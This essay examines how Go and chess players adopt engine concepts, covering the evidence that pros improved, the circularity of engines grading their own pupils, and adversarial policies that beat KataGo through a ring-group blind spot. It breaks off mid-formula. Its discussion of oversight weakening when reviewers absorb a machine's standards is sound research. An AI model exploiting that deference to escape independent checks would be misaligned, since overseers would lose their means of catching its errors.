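# When people adopt a machine's concepts: learning, manipulation and circular oversight

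## What it means for people's concepts to move toward a machine's

People and AI systems often judge the same things, such as a chess position or the quality of an essay, and often disagree. Convergence is a rise over time in the agreement between their judgements, and it can happen because either side changes. Engineers can retrain the system until it matches people, which is the usual aim of research on AI alignment. People can also change their own judgements after studying the system's output or working with it every day. The rise in agreement looks the same whether the judgements they adopt are right or wrong.

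The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a familiar way of pressing on an opposing stone, but played farther from the edge of the board than usual. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, as DeepMind's head recalls (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*), but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities until this move changed his mind. Professionals soon began to try AlphaGo's ideas. The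 documented cases from the following year involve moves other than the 37th. Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe an early invasion of the corner that conventional theory rejected and that at least one professional had already played in an official game.

### Concepts, and the part only the machine has

A concept is a reusable way of sorting or judging cases that helps with a task and that its owner can teach to someone else. This definition is close to the one in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, where Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call a concept a "unit of knowledge". They call it "knowledge" because it helps to solve a task, and a "unit" because it carries no irrelevant information. Their everyday example is a beak. Someone who understands what a beak is, rather than having memorised the answer for one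 photograph, can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) builds an economic model around this ability to handle new cases, in which an agent represents each situation as a combination of concepts. In the model, conceptual knowledge improves predictions about unfamiliar cases and helps people choose which questions to ask.

Some researchers use the word "concept" much more loosely. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value for a given input is some function of the machine. "The machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires" both qualify. Many such concepts would be of no use to anyone who learned them.

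Schut and colleagues represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H contains what humans know and what that knowledge enables them to do, and M contains the same for the machine. The overlap is what both know, H minus M is what only people know, and M minus H is what only the machine knows. AlphaGo's move 37 is the standard example of machine-only knowledge. Schut and colleagues criticize most research that tries to explain AI systems for looking only at the overlap. They searched for machine-only concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess.

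The picture is useful but leaves out two things. First, a machine can outplay people by calculating more, without having any knowledge they could learn. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and separate raw computing power from new knowledge and from new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. A superhuman result is therefore weak evidence of a teachable concept. Second, M contains only the machine's knowledge, but any real machine also makes false judgements, and a person cannot tell from an unfamiliar judgement's strangeness whether it is true. The commentators on move 37 faced this problem. They wrongly guessed that the move was a mistake, which was not unreasonable given how it looked.

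### Two routes to agreement

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that machines must be fitted to human concepts before any attempt to give them human values, since people and machines with different concepts cannot even state a shared goal. The paper borrows an example from developmental psychology. Young children who watch the same quantity of liquid go into a tall thin glass and a short wide one believe that the tall glass holds more. An adult and a child may therefore struggle to agree on a fair division of juice, because the child lacks the concept of volume. A more serious mismatch arose with an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background. Anyone who adopted that concept would be worse at recognising wolves.

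For cases like the wolf, fitting the machine to people is clearly the right repair. The juice example is less one-sided. That disagreement is settled when the child acquires the adult's concept, because the adult's is the better one. Rane and colleagues cast people as the adult, but in Go after 2016 people were closer to the child. Training AlphaGo to stop playing moves like the 37th would have produced agreement by discarding knowledge. Rane and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that unfamiliar behaviour may be highly desirable where the aim is discovery, but object to it in systems such as self-driving cars that have to operate among people.

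The other route is for people to adapt. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and found that the field largely treats alignment as a one-way process in which the human doesn't change. Shen and colleagues propose a second direction of research, "Aligning Humans to AI", on how people's thinking and behaviour change in response to AI systems, partly because these changes happen anyway. They cite research in which writers who worked with an AI assistant came to see and practise writing differently, and so needed different things from the next assistant. Despite its name, the proposed direction includes learning to *critique* AI. Adaptation doesn't have to bring people's concepts closer to the machine's, because a person can come to understand a system much better while agreeing with it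 less.

The evidence that mutual adaptation helps is weaker than it can appear. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, tested it on a navigation task in which an AI sees a small patch of an 8-by-8 grid, its partner sees the whole map, and the two exchange short coded messages. Pairs reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes when both sides adapted and in 70.3% when only the AI did. But the "human" partner was a neural network, with programmed noise in its messages and a 10% chance of revising its code when a message or instruction arrived. No people took part, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. The main text also doesn't explain why none of the variant runs, in which the researchers changed one component or setting at a time, succeeded more than 15.6% of the time. The experiment tested two programs learning to signal to each other, so it doesn't measure what people would gain or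 lose from mutual adaptation.

### Four things a person can take from a machine

"Adopting a machine's judgement" can mean several things. Suppose a Go player studies with an engine, a program that plays the game and scores positions and moves. The engine recommends an early corner invasion, and she plays it. She has taken one answer from the engine and is no better off in her next game.

If a Go player starts to invade corners early in most of her games because the engine usually does, she has picked up a habit from it. Habits are a large part of what professional players now take from engines. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train daily by replicating the moves that programs suggest, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. Unlike the engine's answer for a single position, a habit can be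 applied to positions the player has not seen before, but it gives her no way to spot the exceptions.

To have the concept, she would need to understand why the move works. Baker and Hui explain that the textbook invasion gave the opponent too much "influence", the effect stones have on the area around them. AlphaGo skipped some of the usual exchanges, took the corner and conceded only moderate influence. In the "Magic Sword", a different and famously complicated corner sequence, it let the opponent build a powerful wall, then showed through its play that the wall was less valuable than it looked. A player who has learned to judge the value of influence more carefully can use that skill in both sequences, and in positions that resemble neither.

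People can easily mistake a habit for a concept they have learned. In the discussion of *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter draws a comparison with mathematics, where following a proof is usually far easier than constructing one. An engine's move can seem obvious once it is on the screen, yet the player may still be unable to find the next one unaided. A better test comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 sorted learning programs into three grades. A weak learner improves its own predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches it to a human who can then use it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the ultra-strong standard to AI in research, requiring that scientists taught by the machine be able to solve problems they could not solve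 before. A fluent explanation does not guarantee this. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) trained people to choose the most informative examples in a task about electrical circuits, then tested them on two other domains with the same underlying structure. Some participants taught themselves, some read explanations that a language model had helped to generate, and some read short explanations by experts. The generated explanations were not enough to teach the strategy.

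Finally, the player might adopt the engine's standard for judging moves. She used to call a move good if it helped her win, and now she calls it good if it raises the engine's score. With a strong engine the two standards usually agree, so the change may do her little harm. Outside games, it can matter a great deal. *Agentic Interpretability* describes a hypothetical person who learns through conversation that a language model rates flowery responses highly. Researchers then test how well the person can predict the model's ratings. Someone who knows this fact about the model but still dislikes flowery prose would pass, and so would someone who has come to believe that flowery prose is better.

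For human oversight of AI, the standard matters most, because people use it to catch mistakes in everything else. A reviewer with sound standards can reject a bad answer, notice that a habit keeps failing, or find the cases where a concept misleads. In circular oversight, the standard itself has come from the machine, so the reviewer judges the machine by its own standard and their approval is no longer an independent check. The problem can also reinforce itself, because developers commonly train language models on people's rankings of the models' outputs. A standard that people picked up from one model can then enter the training of the next as apparently human feedback.

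People should sometimes let a machine change their standards. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* says the commentators first called the move a "misclick", then failed to understand it, then judged it a kind of move known to be bad, and only then accepted it. The contributor adds that a commentator's judgment is normally treated as final because nobody stronger is present. The rest of the game showed that the old standard was wrong.

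### Why agreement is not enough

A rise in agreement between a person and a machine doesn't show whether the person has become more accurate. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no judgement on 100 items, and they disagree on 30. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right on each of the 30. If the person adopts all the machine's answers, agreement rises from 70% to 100%, however many of the 30 the machine got right. If the machine was right on 20, the person gains 20 correct answers and loses 10, so accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If it was right on only 10, accuracy falls by 10 points. In general, if the machine was right on *k* of the 30, the person's score changes by *k* − (30 − *k*) = 2*k* − 30, which is positive only when *k* is above 15.

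To put absolute numbers on this, assume that both are right on 60 of the 70 items on which they already agreed.

| Machine right on | What changes | Agreement afterwards | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | Person adopts all the machine's answers | 100% | 70% → 80% |
| 10 of 30 | Person adopts all the machine's answers | 100% | 80% → 70% |
| 20 of 30 | Engineers fit the machine to all the person's answers | 100% | 70% → 70% |
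| 20 of 30 | Person adopts only the machine's 20 correct answers | 90% | 70% → 90% |

The best outcome in the table has the least agreement. A person who could tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones would end up more accurate than either was at the start, and would still disagree with the machine about 10 items. Both are wrong throughout on another 10 items, and comparing their answers can never reveal those errors.

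Telling the rows apart requires an outside check, meaning a test of the judgements that relies neither on the machine nor on people it has influenced. Someone who wants to know only whether adoption helped can check just the 30 disputed items, or a random sample of them, because the 70 agreed items cancel out of the calculation. Measuring anyone's overall accuracy requires checking the agreed items too.

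Games are good for studying convergence because they provide such a check. The rules determine who has won, and Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because Elo ratings, which are based on players' results, measure the strength of both people and programs. Even this check is limited, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. AlphaGo's victory in the second game is therefore stronger evidence for its play as a whole than for any one move. It also doesn't show that a human who copied move 37 would know how to follow it up.

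A second machine is a poor substitute for an independent check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later engine, would make one other exchange first and then play move 37 too. This is somewhat reassuring, but KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and programs that learn in similar ways can share mistakes. A panel of today's professionals would not be independent either, given how they train. The professionals of early 2016 were independent of AlphaGo, but many of them would have rejected move 37, so an outside check has to be accurate as well as independent.

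## Go: professional play after AlphaGo

Go provides an unusually good record of people adopting a machine's judgements, because collectors have saved the moves of more than 100,000 professional games and the programs that changed professional play appeared on known dates. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so after March 2016 professionals could replay its games but could not use it to analyse their own positions. From February 2017 they could use the engine Leela for this, and the open-source Leela Zero followed in October.

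### What the players adopted

Professional play changed most clearly in the corners. Players memorise standard corner sequences, called joseki. A good joseki leaves both sides with equal chances, so each one reflects a shared view of what a fair exchange looks like. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in the corner where the first fight took place, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five patterns that dominated before the Go program Leela quickly went out of use. Of the five that dominated afterwards, four had been rare, and the most common rose from almost 0% of play to 18.7%.

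Players also became more alike. The four most popular patterns together made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, then reached 37% after Leela. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares, *H* = Σ*s*ᵢ², and 1/*H* is the number of equally popular patterns that would give the same value. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. Because the index squares each share, one very popular pattern can dominate it. A share of 18.7% contributes 0.187² ≈ 0.035, which is about 70% of the new total if that share and the index peaked in the same year.

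The strongest players converged most on the same corner patterns. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand the engine's suggestions better and can work out how to play on from them. More thorough preparation by top players could also produce this difference. Both explanations fit the researchers' other finding, that players now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later parts of the game, which they can't prepare.

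*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), by contrast, finds that the disruption after AlphaGo was modest and short, based on 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Year-to-year change in the opening spiked in 2018 and then fell back to its earlier level. Variety in the opening reached its lowest point in 2012, before any engine could beat a top professional, and rose moderately when stronger engines arrived. The opening experiments of the early 1930s, and the disappearance of most of them after the Second World War, were far larger changes.

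The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Beheim tracked mainly the first two moves, which determine a game's family of openings. Players have used only 256 such pairs in four centuries, and eight cover 90% of games. Professionals can keep the same first two moves and still change everything they play in the corners afterwards. Beheim's measure of change also compares each year with the one before, so it falls once players settle into new habits, even if they never return to the old ones. A short spike therefore means that professionals switched quickly, and the switch may have lasted.

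Beheim also notes that engines which learned only by playing themselves came to favour the main families of openings that people had already settled on. Because neither side learned from the other, their agreement is good evidence that the human theory was sound. Deference to stronger players also predates engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the best players of the century, criticised as poor a particular eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. The move vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

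In a third study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening and measured how much unresolved conflict a position holds. They treated each group of stones and each contested area as a node in a network. To find the links, they repeatedly added a stone at random and used KataGo to estimate how the expected ownership of each area changed. Two areas are strongly linked if they are close together and their expected ownership changes together. The position's "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and it is high when one move can affect many fights at once. They summed the average tension over the first 200 moves to get a figure for each period.

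Professional games since 2016 have more tension than earlier ones, close to the level in games between engines. Better play alone probably doesn't explain this, since tension falls as skill rises among amateurs. But the increase began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect this date with early programs such as *Crazy Stone*, but those programs were still far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The rise peaked in 2016–2019, so engines may have strengthened a trend they did not start. The data can't show precisely when the increase began, because they are grouped into four-year periods of about 150 games each.

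Professionals also did not pick up the simplest features of machine play. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than people do. Modern professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures compared with their predecessors. Leela Zero, which is closer to the programs professionals study with, places stones much as people do, so they had little to copy on these measures. Cerioli and colleagues still conclude that human play has moved toward the engines', because modern games resemble engine games in their tension and in the number of stones captured.

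The most direct measure of agreement is how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move. According to Korean Baduk League figures reported by Live in the Future, the average professional does so 28.5% of the time, and Shin Jin-seo over 37%. But strong players often find the same good move independently, and a match rate at one moment can't show how much of the agreement is new. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of moves in professional games going back to 1950 matched KataGo's choice, although most of those games predate strong engines. The paper counted only the first 60 moves of each game, so its percentage may not be comparable with the league figures.

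It also can't show understanding. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that even top players do not understand all of the engines' moves. Towforce (2026) quotes the passage in *Article*, on a chess-programming forum. In the same passage, Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, compares the new style of study to copying "from an answer key".

### Did their moves get better?

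Lee's complaint would matter less to a professional if the answers were right and the copying won games. Shin and colleagues tried to measure the improvement by having KataGo re-examine 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player had actually made. The decision quality index is

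DQI = 100 − (*W*ₑ − *W*ₕ),

where *W*ₑ is the win rate in per cent after the engine's move and *W*ₕ the win rate after the human's. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 54% chance after its own choice and 51% after the move Black played. The move cost 3 percentage points, so it scores 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. A move identical to the engine's scores 100.

The average quality of professional moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a separate study of 749,190 moves, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Players made fewer and smaller errors and agreed more with the engine, with the largest gains early in the game. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) put the improvement at about half a percentage point per move within a year, levelling off at two points in less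 than two years. Weaker professionals improved more than stronger ones, although the strongest converged most on the new corner patterns. The strongest players probably had less room to improve, but the contrast is a reason not to use adoption as a measure of benefit.

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more inventive. They compared each game with all earlier games in the database and found the first move at which its sequence became new. The novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so earlier novelty scores higher. A game that is first new at move 9 scores 51. New sequences should come later as the database grows, and for decades they did, but after the engines arrived they suddenly came earlier.

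To connect the two findings, the researchers compared the quality of these first new moves with all other moves, before and after the engines. The table gives their estimates in DQI points, where zero is an ordinary move from before the engines.

| | Before engines | After engines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

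New moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones, but they started out worse and remained slightly worse. They are also rare. If the comparison labels one move per game as new, as the novelty index does, their extra gain of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves. Almost all of the measured improvement was therefore in ordinary moves, and the paper's title gives novelty more credit than this comparison supports. Novelty could have helped indirectly by making players more willing to question old theory. Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused the improvement.

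### Memorising a corner, facing a new board

Players might have raised both scores just by reciting engine moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways, three of which looked at quality. First, they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining 60% had improved too. Second, they found that quality also rose in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have departed from every earlier game in the database, so a player can't have memorised the whole position. Third, they found that players had improved their replies to an opponent who had just left the engine's preferred line, where someone reciting that line would have no prepared answer.

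The other two tests concerned novelty. New moves came earlier even when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. They also came earlier when the researchers added 600,000 engine-generated moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as new. Shin and colleagues conclude from all these tests that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

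The competitive player tuesdaybornwhale objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the tests look for the wrong kind of memory. Chess players can memorise whole positions, whereas Go players memorise what to do in one corner, and early in the game the corners barely affect each other. In an example from the writer's own practice, the game at move 36 had been "new" for thirty moves, according to a database of 80,000 games, but both players had so far made only moves that were memorised in their local setting. The writer estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

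This objection weakens all three tests of quality. A board that is new at move 21 can consist entirely of familiar corners. The opponent's departure from the engine's first choice is often familiar too, because early positions tend to have more than ten moves that the engine rates almost equally. For the same reason, a player who plays the engine's second choice from memory will differ from its "best" move and still score close to 100.

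The tests of novelty have the same weakness, because professionals could all work from the same short list of patterns and still produce a new board in nearly every game. Suppose players choose independently in each corner from 20 patterns, the effective number that Choi and colleagues' index implies after 2017. Four corners then allow 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, more than all the games in Beheim's four-century collection, even before counting the different orders in which players can take the corners. Adding some engine games to the database would cover few of these combinations.

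Measured novelty and uniformity can rise together because the novelty index compares a game with past games, whereas the concentration index compares players with their contemporaries. A corner pattern that nobody played before 2017 makes a game new as soon as it appears, and if everyone then adopts it, diversity falls. Replacing 200 old patterns with 20 new ones would raise both indices. High novelty scores are therefore poor evidence that players have become more independent. A better test would check whether the *corner* sequence is new, and then whether players answer unfamiliar sequences better than their predecessors did.

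The post goes further and argues that professionals have improved only in the first 60 moves, and that these moves almost never decide a game. On this view, players copy the engine's openings without understanding them well enough to play better later in the game.

The point at which the gains stop is less certain than this suggests. The 2023 study examined no moves after the 60th, so its data can't show what happened later. It cites *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), which found improvement in "Moves 1-50" and none readily visible after that. But the 2021 paper counts each player's moves separately, so its 50 moves are 100 on the board, nearly half of an average game of 216 moves. Memorised corners are a much less plausible explanation for gains that last so long. The 2023 paper, which counts both players' moves together, mentions gains only up to move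 50. Both papers found that the improvement is concentrated early, but they used different games and engines and do not settle whether it fades at about move 50 or move 100.

The measure may also hide later progress, because win rates are a distorted scale, as the post explains. On an empty board, the engine used in the post gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44% with 6.5 points. One point is therefore worth 16 percentage points when the game is even, but once one side is far ahead, a much larger mistake may barely change the win rate. The post concludes that the index exaggerates early errors. For the same reason, the index is insensitive to improvement late in the game, when many positions are already decided. If better openings now leave games closer at move 60, the same middle-game mistake would also lower the win rate more than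 it used to, which could cancel out a real gain in skill. Measuring losses in points of territory, which KataGo can estimate, would remove most of this problem.

The critique is right that the memorisation tests don't rule out rote learning, but it doesn't show that players only memorised moves. The data are consistent with players learning corner patterns by rote, but also with players learning to judge openings better and finding the middle game too complicated to study in the same way.

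### Players who lost the engine

All of these comparisons are between different periods, and other things changed in Go around 2017. Military service in South Korea allows a better comparison. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and Shin, Kim and Kim used professionals' service records to identify those who were in the army when engines became available. These players spent most of their time on a base, had short leave every other month and could enter at most one tournament a month. For at least six months, they had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine.

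The researchers measured the gap between each move and Leela Zero's choice, in percentage points of win rate. This reverses the DQI's scale, so a smaller gap is better. After Leela Zero's release, the gap over the first 50 moves shrank among players with access to engines but stayed roughly flat among the soldiers.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), the preprint of the study, reports that after October 2017 the gap shrank by 0.278 percentage points more for players with access to engines than for soldiers (standard error 0.094). Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the difference was 0.076 percentage points (standard error 0.133), which is indistinguishable from zero. Army life might have held players back regardless of engines, so the researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015 and found no significant effect.

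This is the best evidence that engines *caused* the change in how professionals play. The check on the 2015 soldiers is imperfect, because missing a year of study matters less when theory is stable than when everyone else is reworking it. The soldiers of 2018 also lost contact with their colleagues, not only with Leela Zero, so part of what they missed may have been other people's explanations of the engine's moves.

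Shin, Kim and Kim go further, arguing that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's bare moves and began to improve when they could see an engine's "reasoning processes". Leela Zero does show more than AlphaGo's game records. For any position, it lists candidate moves with a win rate and a predicted continuation for each, but none of this explains *why* a move is good. Its release also let players analyse any position as often as they liked, instead of replaying a limited set of games. That would help a player who wanted to memorise the engine's answers just as much as one who wanted to understand them. The army study can't distinguish understanding from memorisation.

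### An engine grading its own pupils

All of these scores have a deeper problem, because players study with an engine and researchers then use an engine to judge whether their moves have improved. In the army study, Leela Zero was one of the engines players learned from and also the one that scored their moves. The 2023 study scored moves with KataGo, which may share some of Leela Zero's mistakes.

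Suppose the engine misjudges a position. It gives its own move a win rate of 55% and the traditional move 50%, but against strong opposition the true figures are 48% and 52%. A player who makes the traditional move scores 95 on the DQI. After a year with the engine, the same player switches to its move and scores 100, although the player's real chance of winning has fallen by 4 percentage points. The DQI can't distinguish this case from genuine learning, because a player who agrees with the engine always scores 100.

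The score can mislead in a second way, even if the engine's estimates are correct. An engine's win rate is its estimate of a player's chance of winning if both sides keep playing about as well as the engine. A move that is best for a player who can find the ten difficult moves that follow may be a mistake for anyone who can't. A weaker player who copies it gets a perfect score for that move but ends up in a worse position later.

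KataGo's evaluations are still useful evidence. It plays far better than any professional, which would be unlikely if its evaluations of openings were usually worse than theirs. Its evaluations of games before 2016 are also fairly independent, since those players had never learned from it. After 2016, players became more like the engine, so its evaluations can't independently show whether they were right to do so. It is reasonable to believe that their openings have improved, but the indices can't show by how much, because an unknown part of the rise is agreement with the engine's errors.

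Game results are a better check, and Shin, Kim and Kim used them to validate their measure. In the first 150 moves, winners had an average gap of 3.43 percentage points from Leela Zero's choices, and losers had a gap of 3.88. The difference is small, but it shows that the engine's judgements predict who wins between people. This is only limited support for those judgements, because a loser's win rate has to fall to zero at some point, and the engine marks the moves on which it falls as bad. The test also pools games from before and after the engines, so it doesn't show that the newer style is stronger.

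Ordinary tournament results can't show that either. Every win is someone else's loss, so if all professionals improve equally, their records against each other stay the same. Matches between players with and without engine access would be informative, but the army study compared the quality of their moves, not their results against each other. A fixed opponent, strong enough to test the best players and unchanged from year to year, would reveal progress by the whole profession.

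### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

An engine can be that opponent, and then it isn't grading the players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). In even games, Lee Sedol had lost 1–4 to AlphaGo in 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie had lost to it 0–3 in 2017.

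The conditions gave Shin Jin-seo an advantage. He received a two-stone handicap, which means that he began with two black stones on the board before KataGo moved. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The same article values the handicap at about 17 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%.

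An engine's win rate, such as the 99% here, describes an engine defending a lead against another engine. Shin Jin-seo had the same handicap in the first game and lost. From a human point of view, the handicap looks much smaller. In *go lives*, the game designer Lantz calls it a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start.

In the second game he relied on preparation, choosing the "flying dagger", a long and intricate corner pattern that professionals have analysed heavily with engines. A large pattern fills part of the board with moves that both sides know, leaving the stronger player less open space to catch up in. 羊城晚报 quotes him as saying that the plan worked in the opening, but that in the middle game he came under great pressure and at one point thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points. If the estimates of the handicap are right, KataGo recovered between 12 and 14 points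 of his lead. In the third game, which had no fierce middle-game fighting, it recovered only 5.5 to 7.

He had used memorised knowledge intelligently, to steer the game toward a position he could defend. He did more than recite an engine's moves, because he had to recognise that a long pattern suited his own situation. His play is also consistent with the move studies, which find the clearest improvement in the opening and the least afterwards.

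The match is weak evidence on whether professionals in general have improved. Three games are too few to show much, because a player with only a one-in-three chance of winning each would still win at least two of them 26% of the time. More importantly, no leading professional from before 2016 played KataGo with two stones, so nobody knows whether Lee Sedol at his best would have done worse. Shin Jin-seo also trains with engines of this kind every day, and may have learned how to handle KataGo in particular. The match does show that today's best player can sometimes hold a two-stone lead against KataGo under these time limits. If organisers repeated the match every year with several players and the same version of the engine, they would begin to have the fixed standard that the profession lacks.

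### A false concept in a superhuman engine

Go engines are sometimes confidently wrong. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo and described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to ordinary amateurs.

The attacker's most effective method exploits a mistake KataGo makes about groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a closed loop, then slowly encloses the loop from outside. Like any other group, the ring needs secure internal spaces to survive, and it has too few. KataGo nevertheless plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, while there is still time to save it. It predicts a win until shortly before the attacker captures the whole ring.

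People can see that the group is in danger. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and beat a KataGo program with it, without a computer's help. So on this one question, an engine that beats every professional has a worse concept of when a group is alive than a competent club player. Checking with a second engine wouldn't have reliably exposed the error, because the same attack also worked against other superhuman programs.

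Repairs have helped but have not solved the problem. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and later versions are more resistant to the original attack. In 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several members of the first team, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired engine. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

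Such rings are rare in professional games, so this error can have had little effect on the scores since 2016. But the scores would miss a mistake that KataGo shares. If a player left a doomed ring undefended because KataGo considered it safe, and made the same move elsewhere on the board that KataGo would have made, that move would score 100 on the decision quality index.

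## Chess: AlphaZero's concepts taught to grandmasters, and everyday training with engines

Go professionals had to work out the ideas behind an engine's moves for themselves. In chess, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that people did not yet have, and taught some of these concepts to four of the world's best players. Almost everyone else who trains with a chess engine sees only its moves and scores. Other studies have followed those players on a much larger scale.

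### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's preferences

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore many continuations and rates one line of play above the others.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often accounts for such a preference, and that the network stores concepts in a simple form. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, its activations. In layer 19, one of the two layers they searched, the list has 16,384 entries. They represented a concept as a list of weights of the same length, *v*. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives *v* · *z*, a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations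 *z*. The score should be higher along the line AlphaZero prefers, so they looked for weights that solve this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t* up to *T*.

*z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations *t* steps into the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ for the activations *t* steps into a rejected line, and *T* for the number of steps compared, which was 5 or 10. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. As written, the conditions are all satisfied if every weight is zero, so a working version needs something more, such as a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

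For example, suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (2, 5) and then (2, 6) along a rejected one. The weights (1, 0) meet the conditions because the first activation is always higher on the preferred line. The weights (0, −1) also meet them because the second activation is always lower. A second rejected line with values (2, 0) and then (3, 0) rules out (0, −1) but not (1, 0). Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several rejected ones for this reason.

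Each preferred line supplies at most a few dozen conditions for 16,384 weights, so finding a vector that satisfies them is weak evidence of a concept. The researchers therefore first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On examples not used in the search, the conditions held about 99% of the time for the presence of a given piece, 92% for standard strategic themes and 76% for the features that the engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. With random weights, they would hold about half the time. Strengthening a good vector for a theme inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. These checks show that the method can recover known concepts, but the team needed other tests for unknown ones.

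### Can it be taught, and is it new?

To find concepts likely to be advanced, Schut and colleagues used positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final program and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to each resulting vector.

The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, called prototypes, by reducing

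loss = Σᵢ KL(*p*(*x*ᵢ), *q*(*x*ᵢ)).

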